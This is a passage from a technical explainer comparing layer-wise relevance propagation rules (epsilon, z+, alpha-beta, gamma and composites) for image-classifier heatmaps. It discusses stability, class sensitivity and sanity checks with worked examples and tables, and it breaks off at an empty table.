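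The two studies seem to disagree about epsilon-LRP, but they tested it in different ways. The photograph study ranked squares of 81 pixels, while rank accuracy depends on individual pixels. Noise that cancels out within a square could therefore do little harm in the first test and a lot in the second. The studies also compared epsilon-LRP with different rules: the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which produces negative relevance, and the z+ rule, which does not. Neither study tested these explanations separately.

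### Three inputs with known equations

The Lorenz-63 study of August 2026 uses a more exact reference than an outline of an object, but its inputs are three numbers rather than pixels. The reference is gradient × input, calculated with the derivatives of the true equations instead of the network's. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* compares the epsilon rule with the z+ rule and the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions.

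The epsilon rule and the γ-rule each had a correlation of 0.95 with the network's gradient × input. The z+ rule's correlation was only 0.68, even though the researchers used it in a single layer and kept the epsilon rule in the others. When they ignored signs, the correlations were 0.90 for the first two rules and 0.50 for the z+ rule. A forecast depends on the balance between opposing influences, but the z+ rule only includes those on one side.

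Except for the z+ rule, every method's relevance sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for that type of method. Correlations with references for other types were only 0.19 to 0.33. Epsilon-LRP's correlation with its own reference is high partly because both are versions of gradient × input. The high correlation is evidence that the network's derivatives resembled the true ones overall, but not that gradient × input is the right measure of what an input contributed.

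The result is also weak evidence about noise in image heatmaps. The network had only three hidden layers of at most 128 neurons each, and its inputs, unlike pixels, were not arranged in space and so could not form regions. Epsilon-LRP can therefore do well on this system and still scatter relevance across a photograph.

### Reading pixels and regions

Adding up relevance over a region removes some of the noise, because the positive and negative jumps from one switching neuron tend to cancel. The region size needed depends on the layer. A first-layer neuron in VGG-16 receives input from 3 × 3 pixels and a second-layer neuron from 5 × 5, so their jumps mostly cancel within a region somewhat larger than those areas. Neurons in higher layers receive input from much larger areas, so their jumps can shift relevance from one region to another. Biases also prevent exact cancellation.

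With a tiny epsilon, a single pixel's relevance reliably measures only the pixel's value times the derivative of the score with respect to it. It doesn't show that the network needs the pixel, that removing the pixel would change the score in the direction its sign suggests, or that a neighbour that is paler in the heatmap matters less. High total relevance across a region is better evidence that the network used something there. To test this, one can replace the region's pixels, preferably trying more than one replacement value, and compare the drop in score with the drop from replacing other regions of the same size.

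Knowing which region a heatmap highlights is often enough to find a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a network trained to recognise smiles in photographs that had a watermark in the corner. The watermark was usually bolder when the person smiled. The LRP heatmaps clearly highlighted the watermark, and for some smiling faces they showed hardly any relevance on the mouth.

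Even when a heatmap highlights the correct region, it shows only where the evidence was. In another experiment from the same study, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. The network recognised some zeros by colour and others by shape, but both properties occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap can't show which one the network used. A sensible-looking heatmap also doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the image may not contain the misleading feature. The study recommends sorting many heatmaps into groups to find the network's different strategies, and notes that shrinking the heatmaps first can make the grouping more robust.

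Trusting a highlighted region because it makes sense to a person is also risky, since a network can classify an image correctly using features that no person would choose. Ranguelova, Pauwels and Berkhout (2018), in *Evaluating layer-wise relevance propagation explainability maps for artificial neural networks*, examined reports that LRP heatmaps correlate with interpretable image features and proposed refining those claims. Such a correlation would make a heatmap plausible without showing that the network uses those features.

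## Rules that favour positive contributions

When a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, epsilon-LRP limits the resulting distortion by discarding most of the neuron's relevance. The αβ-rule, which Bach and colleagues proposed in the same paper, keeps the relevance and fixes in advance how much goes to the positive contributions and how much to the negative ones. Its simplest case, the z+ rule, gives none to the negative contributions. The z+ rule produced the steady curves for the sliding digit and the high scores on CLEVR-XAI.

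### Fixed shares for each side

For a neuron k, let P_k be the sum of its positive contributions and N_k the size of the sum of its negative ones. Without a bias, the pre-activation is P_k − N_k. The αβ-rule is

R_j = Σ_k (α · z_jk⁺ / P_k − β · z_jk⁻ / N_k) · R_k, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Here z_jk⁺ is the contribution of j if positive and zero otherwise, and z_jk⁻ is the size of the contribution if negative and zero otherwise. The inputs with positive contributions together receive α times the neuron's relevance, and those with negative contributions together receive −β times. Because α − β = 1, the total relevance stays the same. Some papers write β with the opposite sign, so α + β = 1.

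Without a bias, LRP-0 gives the positive contributions P_k / (P_k − N_k) times the neuron's relevance, so it acts like an αβ-rule whose α differs from neuron to neuron and has no upper limit. This α is 2 for contributions of 2 and −1, and 500 for contributions of 5 and −4.99.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula becomes the z+ rule:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk⁺ / P_k) · R_k

In the small network from the earlier sections, the neuron h_2 has contributions of 2 and −1 for the image (2, 1), and a relevance of 2. The z+ rule gives (2/2)·2 = 2 to pixel 1 and 0 to pixel 2, whereas LRP-0 gave them 4 and −2. The fractions z_jk⁺ / P_k lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so no share can exceed the neuron's relevance. If the logit is positive and every layer uses the rule, no relevance is negative or larger than the logit.

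This also removes the jump that LRP-0 produced when h_2 switched off:

| | Image (1.01, 1) | Image (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3.03 and −1 | 1 and 1.01 |
| z+ rule | 1.03 and 1 | 1 and 1.01 |

Close to its threshold, h_2 has a relevance of only 0.02, and the z+ rule can't amplify it, so the continuity score for this pair falls from 286 to about 3. However, pixel 2 has positive relevance in both images, although setting it to zero would raise the logit by about 1 in each case. Epsilon-LRP with ε = 0.1 made the same error and also lost a tenth of the logit.

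Both rules are undefined for some neurons. A neuron that is active only because of its bias may have no positive contributions, in which case P_k is zero and the z+ rule divides by zero. With α = 2, a neuron without negative contributions makes the second fraction undefined, and code that sets this fraction to zero distributes twice the relevance the neuron received.

### The γ-rule lies in between

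The γ-rule keeps the negative contributions but gives the positive ones extra weight:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk + γ · z_jk⁺) / (P_k − N_k + γ · P_k) · R_k

The γ-rule is the same as LRP-0 when γ = 0, and it approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. Tutorial code from TU Berlin covers LRP-0, epsilon-LRP and the γ-rule with one formula, which replaces each weight w with a modified weight ρ(w) and adds epsilon to the denominator. A user can therefore combine the γ-rule with an epsilon.

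The table shows what fraction of a neuron's relevance its two inputs receive:

| Rule | Contributions 2 and −1 | Contributions 5 and −4.99 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 and −1 | 500 and −499 |
| Epsilon-LRP, ε = 0.1 | 1.82 and −0.91 | 45.5 and −45.4 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 1.67 and −0.67 | 4.96 and −3.96 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 2.00 and −1.00 |
| z+ rule | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

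For an active neuron without a bias, P_k is larger than N_k, so the γ-rule gives the positive side less than 1 + 1/γ times the relevance, however closely the contributions cancel. Unlike the αβ-rule, it also gives the negative input a smaller share when its contribution is small compared with the positive one.

### The deep Taylor argument for the z+ rule

Bach and colleagues chose their formulas largely by intuition. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a derivation. They start from a root point, a reference image similar to the original but without the object, so that the network's score for it is zero. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives each pixel the relevance

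R_i = (derivative of the score at the root point) × (pixel value − its value at the root point)

Finding a good root point for a whole network is slow and may fail. Samek and colleagues add that only a few of the many possible root points are meaningful, and that a network can behave erratically at a root point even slightly outside the range of realistic images. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes a separate, much simpler expansion for every neuron.

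The z+ rule finds its reference point by keeping the inputs with negative weights fixed and scaling the others down until the neuron is about to switch off. For h_2 and the image (2, 1), that point is (1, 1). Only pixel 1 differs between the image and the reference point, so the rule attributes the whole activation to pixel 1. If a neuron has several inputs with positive weights, they all shrink by the same factor, so their shares are proportional to their contributions.

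The derivation depends on the choice of reference. Expanding around the nearest point where h_2 reaches zero, (1.5, 1.5), would split the relevance equally and credit pixel 2 for being dark. One reason to prefer the z+ reference is that it scales activations down, so they can't become negative. The nearest root may require negative activations, which a ReLU never produces. The derivation also assumes that a neuron's relevance is proportional to its activation, which is only approximately true in the lower layers.

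I find a further assumption harder to accept.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues require heatmaps without negative values, and they acknowledge that this assumes the network contains no contradictory evidence. But h_2 does contain such evidence, because its contributions are 2 and −1. The same researchers also show that conservation and positivity together do not determine a unique heatmap, since spreading the score evenly over the image satisfies both.

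A newer, broader derivation in *Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) obtains gradients and the whole αβ family from a two-player game on the network's graph. Because it covers every value of α, it doesn't by itself give a reason to prefer one.

### Separate rules for the pixel layer

The z+ reference doesn't suit pixels, which can have negative values. Montavon's VGG-16 code uses a separate formula for the last step, the zB rule from deep Taylor decomposition. This rule uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values, l and h. A pixel with value x and weight w contributes w·(x − l) if the weight is positive and |w|·(h − x) if it is negative. Each pixel's share is its contribution divided by the sum of all the contributions.

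Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a neuron has two input pixels with values 0.75 and 0.1 and weights 2 and −1. Its pre-activation is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. The first pixel counts for 2 · 0.75 = 1.5 and the second for 1 · (1 − 0.1) = 0.9, so a relevance of 1.4 splits into 0.875 and 0.525. LRP-0 would give 1.5 and −0.1. The second pixel now receives positive relevance for being dark, because a brighter pixel would have lowered the pre-activation.

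The flat rule, which is simpler still, divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs, so each of the 27 values in a patch of 3 × 3 colour pixels gets 1/27. Shifting all the pixel values and correcting the bias to match changes neither rule's result, so both rules remove the dependence on pixel coding that Venter's experiments showed, at least in this layer. But the flat rule discards all information about which pixels within the patch mattered.

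### Composites

Uniform z+ has a serious weakness at the output. Suppose a second class in the small network has the logit h_1 − 4h_2, which is 3 − 4 = −1 for the image (2, 1). The three options give:

| Rules | Relevance of h_1 and h_2 | Relevance of pixels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 in both layers | 3 and −4 | −6 and 5 |
| z+ rule in both layers | −1 and 0 | −0.67 and −0.33 |
| LRP-0 above, z+ rule below | 3 and −4 | −2 and 1 |

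The z+ rule passes the negative logit to h_1, the only neuron that supported the class. This gives both h_1 and pixel 2 the wrong sign. Pixel 2 should have positive relevance, because setting it to zero would lower the logit from −1 to −6. The combination of rules in the last row, called a composite, keeps the signs that LRP-0 gives, with smaller relevances.

*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes how using different rules in different layers became common practice. Researchers use LRP-0 or epsilon-LRP with a small epsilon in the fully connected layers near the output, the αβ-rule with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers, and often the flat or zB rule at the pixels. The Zennit library includes a ready-made version called EpsilonPlusFlat.

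The composite also reduces the number of layers in which a switching neuron can cause a disproportionate jump. VGG-16 has 15 layers with ReLUs, but only two are in the fully connected part. If two similar images share 95% of their active neurons in each layer, the counting argument from the shattered-gradients research gives a correlation between their derivatives of 0.90 after two layers and 0.46 after 15. These figures are rough estimates because the argument assumes random weights. In the layers below, the z+ rule then passes on the remaining differences without enlarging them.

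The level of detail in the heatmap depends on where in the network the flat rule takes over. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' examples, a composite without the flat rule highlighted the fur pattern of a tiger cat, while using the rule in all the convolutional and pooling layers left only a coarse patch over the animal.

### The first measurements of composites

Until 2019, the case for composites rested on how the heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box that annotators had drawn around the object:

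μ = positive relevance in the box / positive relevance in the image

μ_w = μ × (area of the image / area of the box)

If a box covers a quarter of the image and holds 60% of the positive relevance, μ is 0.6 and μ_w is 2.4. A heatmap with the same relevance everywhere has a μ_w of 1.

The experiments used VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and a shallower network, CaffeNet, on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007, which often show objects of several classes. A test before the heatmap comparison covered either the object or its surroundings with average colours. On both datasets, covering the object lowered the logit more than covering its surroundings, which supports using the bounding box as a reference.

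| Method | VOC, μ | VOC, μ_w | ImageNet, μ | ImageNet, μ_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the pixels | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat rule at the pixels | 0.535 | 2.598 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| LRP-0 in all layers | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| αβ-rule in all layers, α = 2 | 0.452 | 1.843 | 0.706 | 1.702 |
| z+ rule in all layers | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
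| Same relevance everywhere | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |

(The published ImageNet results list the uniform α = 2 rule twice. The other row, with a μ_w of 1.797, is probably a mislabelled composite.)

Kohlbrenner and colleagues left out epsilon-LRP because its results were identical to those of LRP-0. The best composite beat LRP-0 on both datasets, and the gap was widest for small objects. For ImageNet boxes that covered at most a quarter of the image, the composite placed 40% of the positive relevance inside the box, compared with 24% for LRP-0.

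Among the uniform rules, LRP-0 did better than the z+ rule on VOC but worse on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's drop on ImageNet to the greater depth of VGG-16, and the z+ rule's low score on VOC to its tendency to highlight every object in the picture, whichever class is being explained. Both explanations are plausible, but the network changed along with the dataset, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

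The composite's lead is also less general than the weighted scores suggest. On ImageNet, the composite with α = 1 had a slightly lower μ than either αβ-rule used uniformly. The measure counts only positive relevance, so it doesn't test whether negative relevance is in the right place. It also penalises a heatmap for showing a shortcut outside the box, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

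### Limits that don't depend on the weights

Localisation and stability are different properties of a heatmap. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) studied how much relevance can vary, and how quickly the average heatmap over altered copies of an image converges, in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*.

They write the αβ-rule as LRP-β, with α = 1 + β, and start the backward pass with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit. For a network of n layers, they prove that a pixel's relevance lies within a range no wider than

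1 if β = 0, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ if β > 0

The weights don't appear in either expression. The corresponding limit for gradients is

2 · Lⁿ⁻¹ · ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_2‖ · … · ‖W_n‖

where L is the steepest slope of the activation function and ‖W‖ measures the size of a layer's weights. Large weights in several layers multiply to an enormous range.

Binder and colleagues note that epsilon-LRP also lacks this independence from the weights. For example, a neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.99 and one with contributions of 500 and −499.99 both have a pre-activation of 0.01. LRP-0 multiplies the relevance by 500 for the first neuron's positive input and by 50,000 for the second's. An epsilon of 0.1 reduces these factors to about 45 and 4,545, but the second is still a hundred times the first. The z+ rule gives a factor of 1 in both cases.

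For β = 1, the limit does not depend on the weights, but it is too large to guarantee anything in practice. With 16 layers, it is 3 · 4¹⁵, or about 3.2 billion, times the relevance at the output. The proof is somewhat loose, because the sum of the absolute relevances can at most triple in each layer. This gives a limit of 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, which is still far too large.

The range determines how many copies the average needs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent values, the average is within t of its long-run value with probability 1 − δ if the number of copies is at least

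m = (range)² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

Keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% probability requires 185 copies when β = 0 and, under the published limit, about 2 × 10²¹ when β = 1. Even for β = 0, the guarantee is more useful for regions than for pixels. Relevance under the z+ rule is never negative and adds up to 1, so a region's share lies between 0 and 1, and an error of 0.1 may be acceptable. The average pixel in a 224 × 224 image has a share of only 0.00002, which is far smaller than that error.

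### How quickly averaged heatmaps settle

Guarantees describe the worst case, so Binder and colleagues also ran an experiment. They used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and three trained networks: ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. They altered each image either by randomly changing its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, or by adding random noise. Adding noise is the basis of SmoothLRP, which averages LRP heatmaps over noisy copies of an image.

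For each image, they averaged the heatmaps of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies, repeated this with a separate set of copies, and measured the distance between the two averages. A small distance means the average has nearly converged. They then divided the median distance for a gradient-based method by the median distance for an LRP rule, so a ratio above 1 favours LRP.

The raw ratios look spectacular. For ResNet-50, they ranged from 447 to 1,796 for gradients against β = 0. But these distances, like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stability score, depend on the magnitude of the relevances, so Binder and colleagues also compared the averages after scaling each one to the same overall length. The ratios for ResNet-50 are then much smaller, and some of them changed in the 2026 supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, published with the version for the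 computer-vision conference CVPR:

| Comparison, after scaling | Noise, 2025 | Colour changes, 2025 | Noise, 2026 | Colour changes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient against β = 0 | 2.2–3.1 | 2.1–3.0 | 1.1–1.2 | 2.0–2.1 |
| Gradient against β = 1 | 1.0–1.3 | 0.9–1.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient × input against β = 0 | 5.4–8.0 | about 3 | 5.5–8.2 | 5.1–5.7 |

A two- to threefold advantage is substantial because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so a method with twice the distance needs about four times as many copies to reach the same error. In the revised figures, though, the advantage over plain gradients nearly vanishes for noise, and β = 1 does worse than the gradient on noise.

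Binder and colleagues didn't run epsilon-LRP. The closest substitute is the last row, gradient × input, which is nearly the same as epsilon-LRP with a tiny epsilon because ResNet-50 uses ReLUs. This result suggests that the z+ rule would have a clear advantage over epsilon-LRP at that setting, but a larger epsilon might narrow the gap.

Part of the advantage may come from the lack of negative values. When heatmaps contain both signs, their values partly cancel in the average, and scaling the small remainder back up enlarges its noise. Adding a large constant to every pixel of a noisy heatmap would also make the scaled averages agree better, without making the heatmap more informative. Agreement between averages therefore shows only that a method is consistent, and Binder and colleagues explicitly decline to name a best method.

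### Choosing β and γ

The experiment also showed that the γ-rule can have a very small denominator, a problem that LRP-0 mostly avoids. A neuron with a positive bias can be active even when its negative contributions outweigh the positive ones. For example, contributions of 1 and −1.99 and a bias of 1.5 give a pre-activation of 0.51. Setting γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution, so if the denominator leaves out the bias, it is 2 − 1.99 = 0.01, and the inputs receive 200 and −199 times the neuron's relevance.

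Binder and colleagues prove a limit for the γ-rule only when γ is larger than (N_k / P_k)² for every neuron with positive contributions. Their lifted-γ rule raises γ to that value wherever the user's choice is too low. In the example, γ becomes 3.96 and the factors shrink to 1.67 and −0.67. On ResNet-50 with colour changes, the ordinary rule with γ = 1,000 had a scaled ratio of 0.2 to 0.3 against the gradient, so its averages were three to five times less settled than the gradient's. Lifting γ raised the ratio to 2.0.

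Faithfulness also depends on β and γ. When Binder and colleagues removed pixels in order of relevance, heatmaps with too high a β or too low a γ did worse. On a different faithfulness measure for the transformer, γ = 5 scored below zero, the lifted version of γ = 5 scored 0.04, and γ = 100 scored 0.03.

Few studies have systematically searched for the best settings. Pahde (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, notes that researchers often neglect this question and that measures of explanation quality partly contradict one another. *EVO-LRP* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that adjusts LRP's settings to improve a chosen measure, such as faithfulness or sparseness, and reports better scores than standard methods. Such a search should do well on the measure it optimises, so it is more informative to test the resulting settings on a measure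 the search did not use.

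## The trade-off between stable heatmaps and class-specific ones

A method that returned the same heatmap every time would pass any consistency test but explain nothing. The z+ rule has some of this problem, because its heatmaps often look the same whichever class it explains (low class sensitivity).

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, compared heatmaps for different classes in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, three networks trained on ImageNet photographs. They used the zB rule at the pixels and the z+ rule in the layers above. For each photograph they made one heatmap for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. All four were nearly identical. When a photograph contained zebras and elephants, the heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted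 both animals.

### LRP as a product of matrices

Each step of LRP multiplies the relevances of one layer by a matrix M. The entry M_jk is the fraction of neuron k's relevance that goes to neuron j, which is z_jk / z_k for LRP-0 and z_jk⁺ / P_k for the z+ rule. Without biases, every column adds up to 1. The whole backward pass is then

R_pixels = M_1 · M_2 · … · M_L · R_output

The matrices depend on the image but not on the class, which enters only through R_output. Two classes can therefore have different heatmaps only if their relevances remain different as the matrices propagate them back to the input.

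Suppose class A gives all its relevance to one neuron and class B gives all of its relevance to another, and each layer below has a matrix with columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6):

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.504 and 0.496 | 0.496 and 0.504 | 0.8% |
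| 5 | 0.50016 and 0.49984 | 0.49984 and 0.50016 | 0.03% |

Each layer shrinks the difference to a fifth, and after five layers no colour scale could show it.

Negative entries can have the opposite effect. The columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also add up to 1, but each layer with this matrix triples the difference, which is 243 times as large after five layers. But the matrix acts on differences in the relevance from above regardless of their cause, so it also triples one that arises because a neuron in a higher layer has switched on or off. The mixing in the z+ rule makes its heatmaps stable but also removes their dependence on the class.

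Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that long products of non-negative matrices normally cause this loss. Such a product approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector c. Multiplying that matrix by any starting relevance gives a multiple of c, so the choice of class affects only the strength and possibly the sign of the heatmap. Normalising the colours then hides the difference in strength.

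Geometrically, the proof starts with the columns of the first matrix, which have no negative entries and so span a cone of directions. Multiplying by the next non-negative matrix mixes these columns using non-negative weights, and every mixture lies inside the cone. The new columns therefore span a narrower cone, and with enough layers the cone shrinks to a line.

The theorem excludes matrix sequences whose limit has a zero column or two columns at right angles. The columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, pass relevance down without mixing it, so the cone never narrows. In convolutional layers, a 1 × 1 filter never mixes relevance from different positions, so the convergence happens separately at each position. Larger filters overlap and do mix positions, but more slowly than fully connected layers.

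The theorem also concerns infinitely many layers, and VGG-16 has only 16. The preprint version, *When Explanations Lie* (2019), tests how fast the convergence is by simulating chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating its filters as 1 × 1. Chains of positive matrices converged exponentially, and after seven multiplications their columns pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error.

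Gu and colleagues attributed the similarity of heatmaps across classes to the pattern of active ReLUs and pooling choices, which is the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation. The behavior of LRP-0 supports their view, because it uses the same pattern but gives different heatmaps for different classes.

### Measuring the loss of class information

Sixt and colleagues tested these predictions on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used 200 validation images and compared LRP rules with other methods that modify the backward pass, including DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values during that pass.

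One test used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to compare each method's heatmap for the correct class with its heatmap for a random class. The z+ rule and other converging methods scored very close to 1, and the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the z+ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by only 0.000371 after scaling.

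*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposed another test, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. The weights hold what the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same without them can't be explaining the prediction. Sixt and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively, starting from the output. The heatmaps split into the same two groups, and the converging methods' heatmaps stayed similar even after some convolutional layers were randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole z+ heatmap, as expected when a logit turns negative, so the researchers measured similarity with both the heatmap and its inverted version and kept the higher score.

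To follow the loss through the network, they replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors and passed both down. At each lower layer they calculated the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. All the methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. With the z+ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The αβ-rule with α = 2 also converged. With α = 5 it converged less on VGG-16, but its heatmaps were noisy.

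In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues compared the vectors separately at each position, so the similarity can be 1 even if the two heatmaps favour different parts of the image. The test with random classes can detect such differences for the z+ rule because it compares whole heatmaps. This limitation of the similarity measure matters for composites because their heatmaps can differ mainly in which regions they favour. With LRP-0 in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones, the heatmaps did respond to randomised weights, but mostly by becoming stronger in some regions and weaker in others. The detail within each region hardly changed. In ResNet-50, which has just one fully connected layer, the composite did not prevent the convergence across the whole image.

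More recent results are consistent with this. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) reports that the heatmaps of the two most probable classes have a rank correlation of 0.76 under LRP-0 and 1.00 under the z+ rule.

The results for LRP-0 carry over to epsilon-LRP with a tiny epsilon. A larger epsilon scales down each column of the matrix but leaves the signs of its entries alone, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either. For the image (2, 1) in the small network, the two classes with logits h_1 + 2h_2 = 5 and h_1 − 4h_2 = −1 give the pixels these relevances:

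| Rule | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 and −1 | −6 and 5 |
| Epsilon-LRP, ε = 1 | 2.92 and −0.21 | −1.25 and 1.38 |
| z+ rule | 4 and 1 | −0.67 and −0.33 |

At ε = 1, epsilon-LRP absorbs much of the relevance but still gives the two classes opposite patterns. The z+ rule assigns most of the relevance to pixel 1 for both classes. Experiments are needed to determine whether large values of epsilon preserve class differences this well in a deep network.

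Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because most photographs in the standard image collections show only one kind of object. They also accept that the problem may do little harm in some applications. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local features may be enough to identify the disease, and there is little conflicting evidence to separate.

### Noise also passes the randomisation test

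Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to invent LRP, objected to using the randomisation test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first showed that its results conflict with those of another kind of test. Guided backpropagation does badly when the network is randomised from the top. But when they replaced the most relevant patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

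Part of their explanation is that noise does well in the randomisation test. SSIM includes a term for the covariance of two heatmaps, which measures how much their values rise and fall together. Two heatmaps of independent random noise have a covariance near zero, so their SSIM is also near zero, which counts as an excellent result in this test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient × input and LRP-0 can pass partly because they are noisy, which is not what the test is meant to reward.

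Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should partly survive the randomisation. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no choice of weights above them can make that pixel matter. When they randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards, features such as the outline of a fish stayed relevant, while the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant. When they randomised one layer near the output of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated, because a skip connection carried the signal past that layer. An unchanged heatmap is correct in that case, because the network still computes largely the same output.

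Even without skip connections, strongly active neurons tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues proved this for a single neuron with random weights. If one of two equally large groups of inputs is at least ten times as active as the other, then by their formula the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a method's heatmaps, but can't rank the methods that pass. That seems right, and it weakens one of the three lines of evidence against the z+ rule. The other two are harder to dismiss. Comparing heatmaps for two classes leaves the network intact, so the objections about skip connections and random weights don't apply. Some similarity between the heatmaps is still reasonable because all classes depend on the same lower layers, but "zebra"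 and "elephant" shouldn't get the same heatmap when both animals are in the picture. The rank-one theorem doesn't depend on SSIM.

The good results with blurred patches are possible even if the heatmaps change little from one class to another. If a photograph contains one object, any heatmap that finds the object will also find the pixels that support the correct class. A fairer test would use heatmaps for a class other than the most probable one.

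### Two quantities from one matrix

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, measure both sides of the trade-off. They explain every class for the same image, divide each heatmap by its sum and put the results side by side as the columns of one matrix. They then compute its singular values, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, which give the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. From these they define

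stability = 1 / σ_1

sensitivity = √(σ_1² + σ_2² + …)

A large σ_1 means that some combination of outputs produces a heatmap with very large values, which typically consist of noise of both signs. If every singular value except σ_1 is zero, the matrix has rank one and all classes share a pattern. The product of stability and sensitivity is the stability-sensitivity metric (SSM). Three matrices with two classes and two pixels show how it behaves:

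| Columns | σ_1 and σ_2 | Stability | Sensitivity | SSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 1 and 0.2 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 3 and 1 | 0.33 | 3.16 | 1.05 |

The name "sensitivity" is somewhat misleading. The last matrix has the highest value because its entries are large, but noise can also make entries large. The SSM corrects for this by dividing by σ_1. It equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and its maximum is the square root of the number of singular values.

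For the γ-rule, which gives positive contributions extra weight, Maess and colleagues derived how γ limits the noise. If P_k and N_k are again the total sizes of neuron k's positive and negative contributions, the absolute values of the shares it passes down add up to

((1 + γ)·P_k + N_k) / ((1 + γ)·P_k − N_k)

Let c be the largest ratio N_k / P_k among the active neurons of a layer. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 if some neuron's contributions nearly cancel. The total absolute relevance can then grow in that layer by a factor of at most

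1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

Multiplying the factors of all the layers gives a limit for the whole network:

| γ | One layer, c = 0.5 | One layer, c = 0.998 | Ten layers, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 3 | 999 | 59,049 |
| 0.04 | 2.85 | 48.5 | about 36,000 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 8.9 | about 4,800 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.0 | 165 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

(A neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.99 has a ratio of 0.998.)

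A small γ thus most affects neurons whose contributions nearly cancel, which are also the ones epsilon suppresses. The limit assumes that positive contributions outweigh negative ones in every active neuron, but a positive bias can activate a neuron where they don't. The limit also covers only stability. As γ grows, the factor approaches 1, but the rule approaches the z+ rule and the heatmaps for different classes become more alike.

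Maess and colleagues varied γ for VGG-16 and for a deliberately deep network trained on handwritten digits, using 100 images for each. They used the γ-rule in every layer but the last of the digit network, and in the first three blocks of VGG-16. In both networks, stability rose with γ and sensitivity fell. They compared the SSM with pixel-flipping and with entropy, which is low when a heatmap concentrates its relevance on few pixels. The best value of γ depended on the measure:

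| Measure | Best γ, digits | Best γ, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
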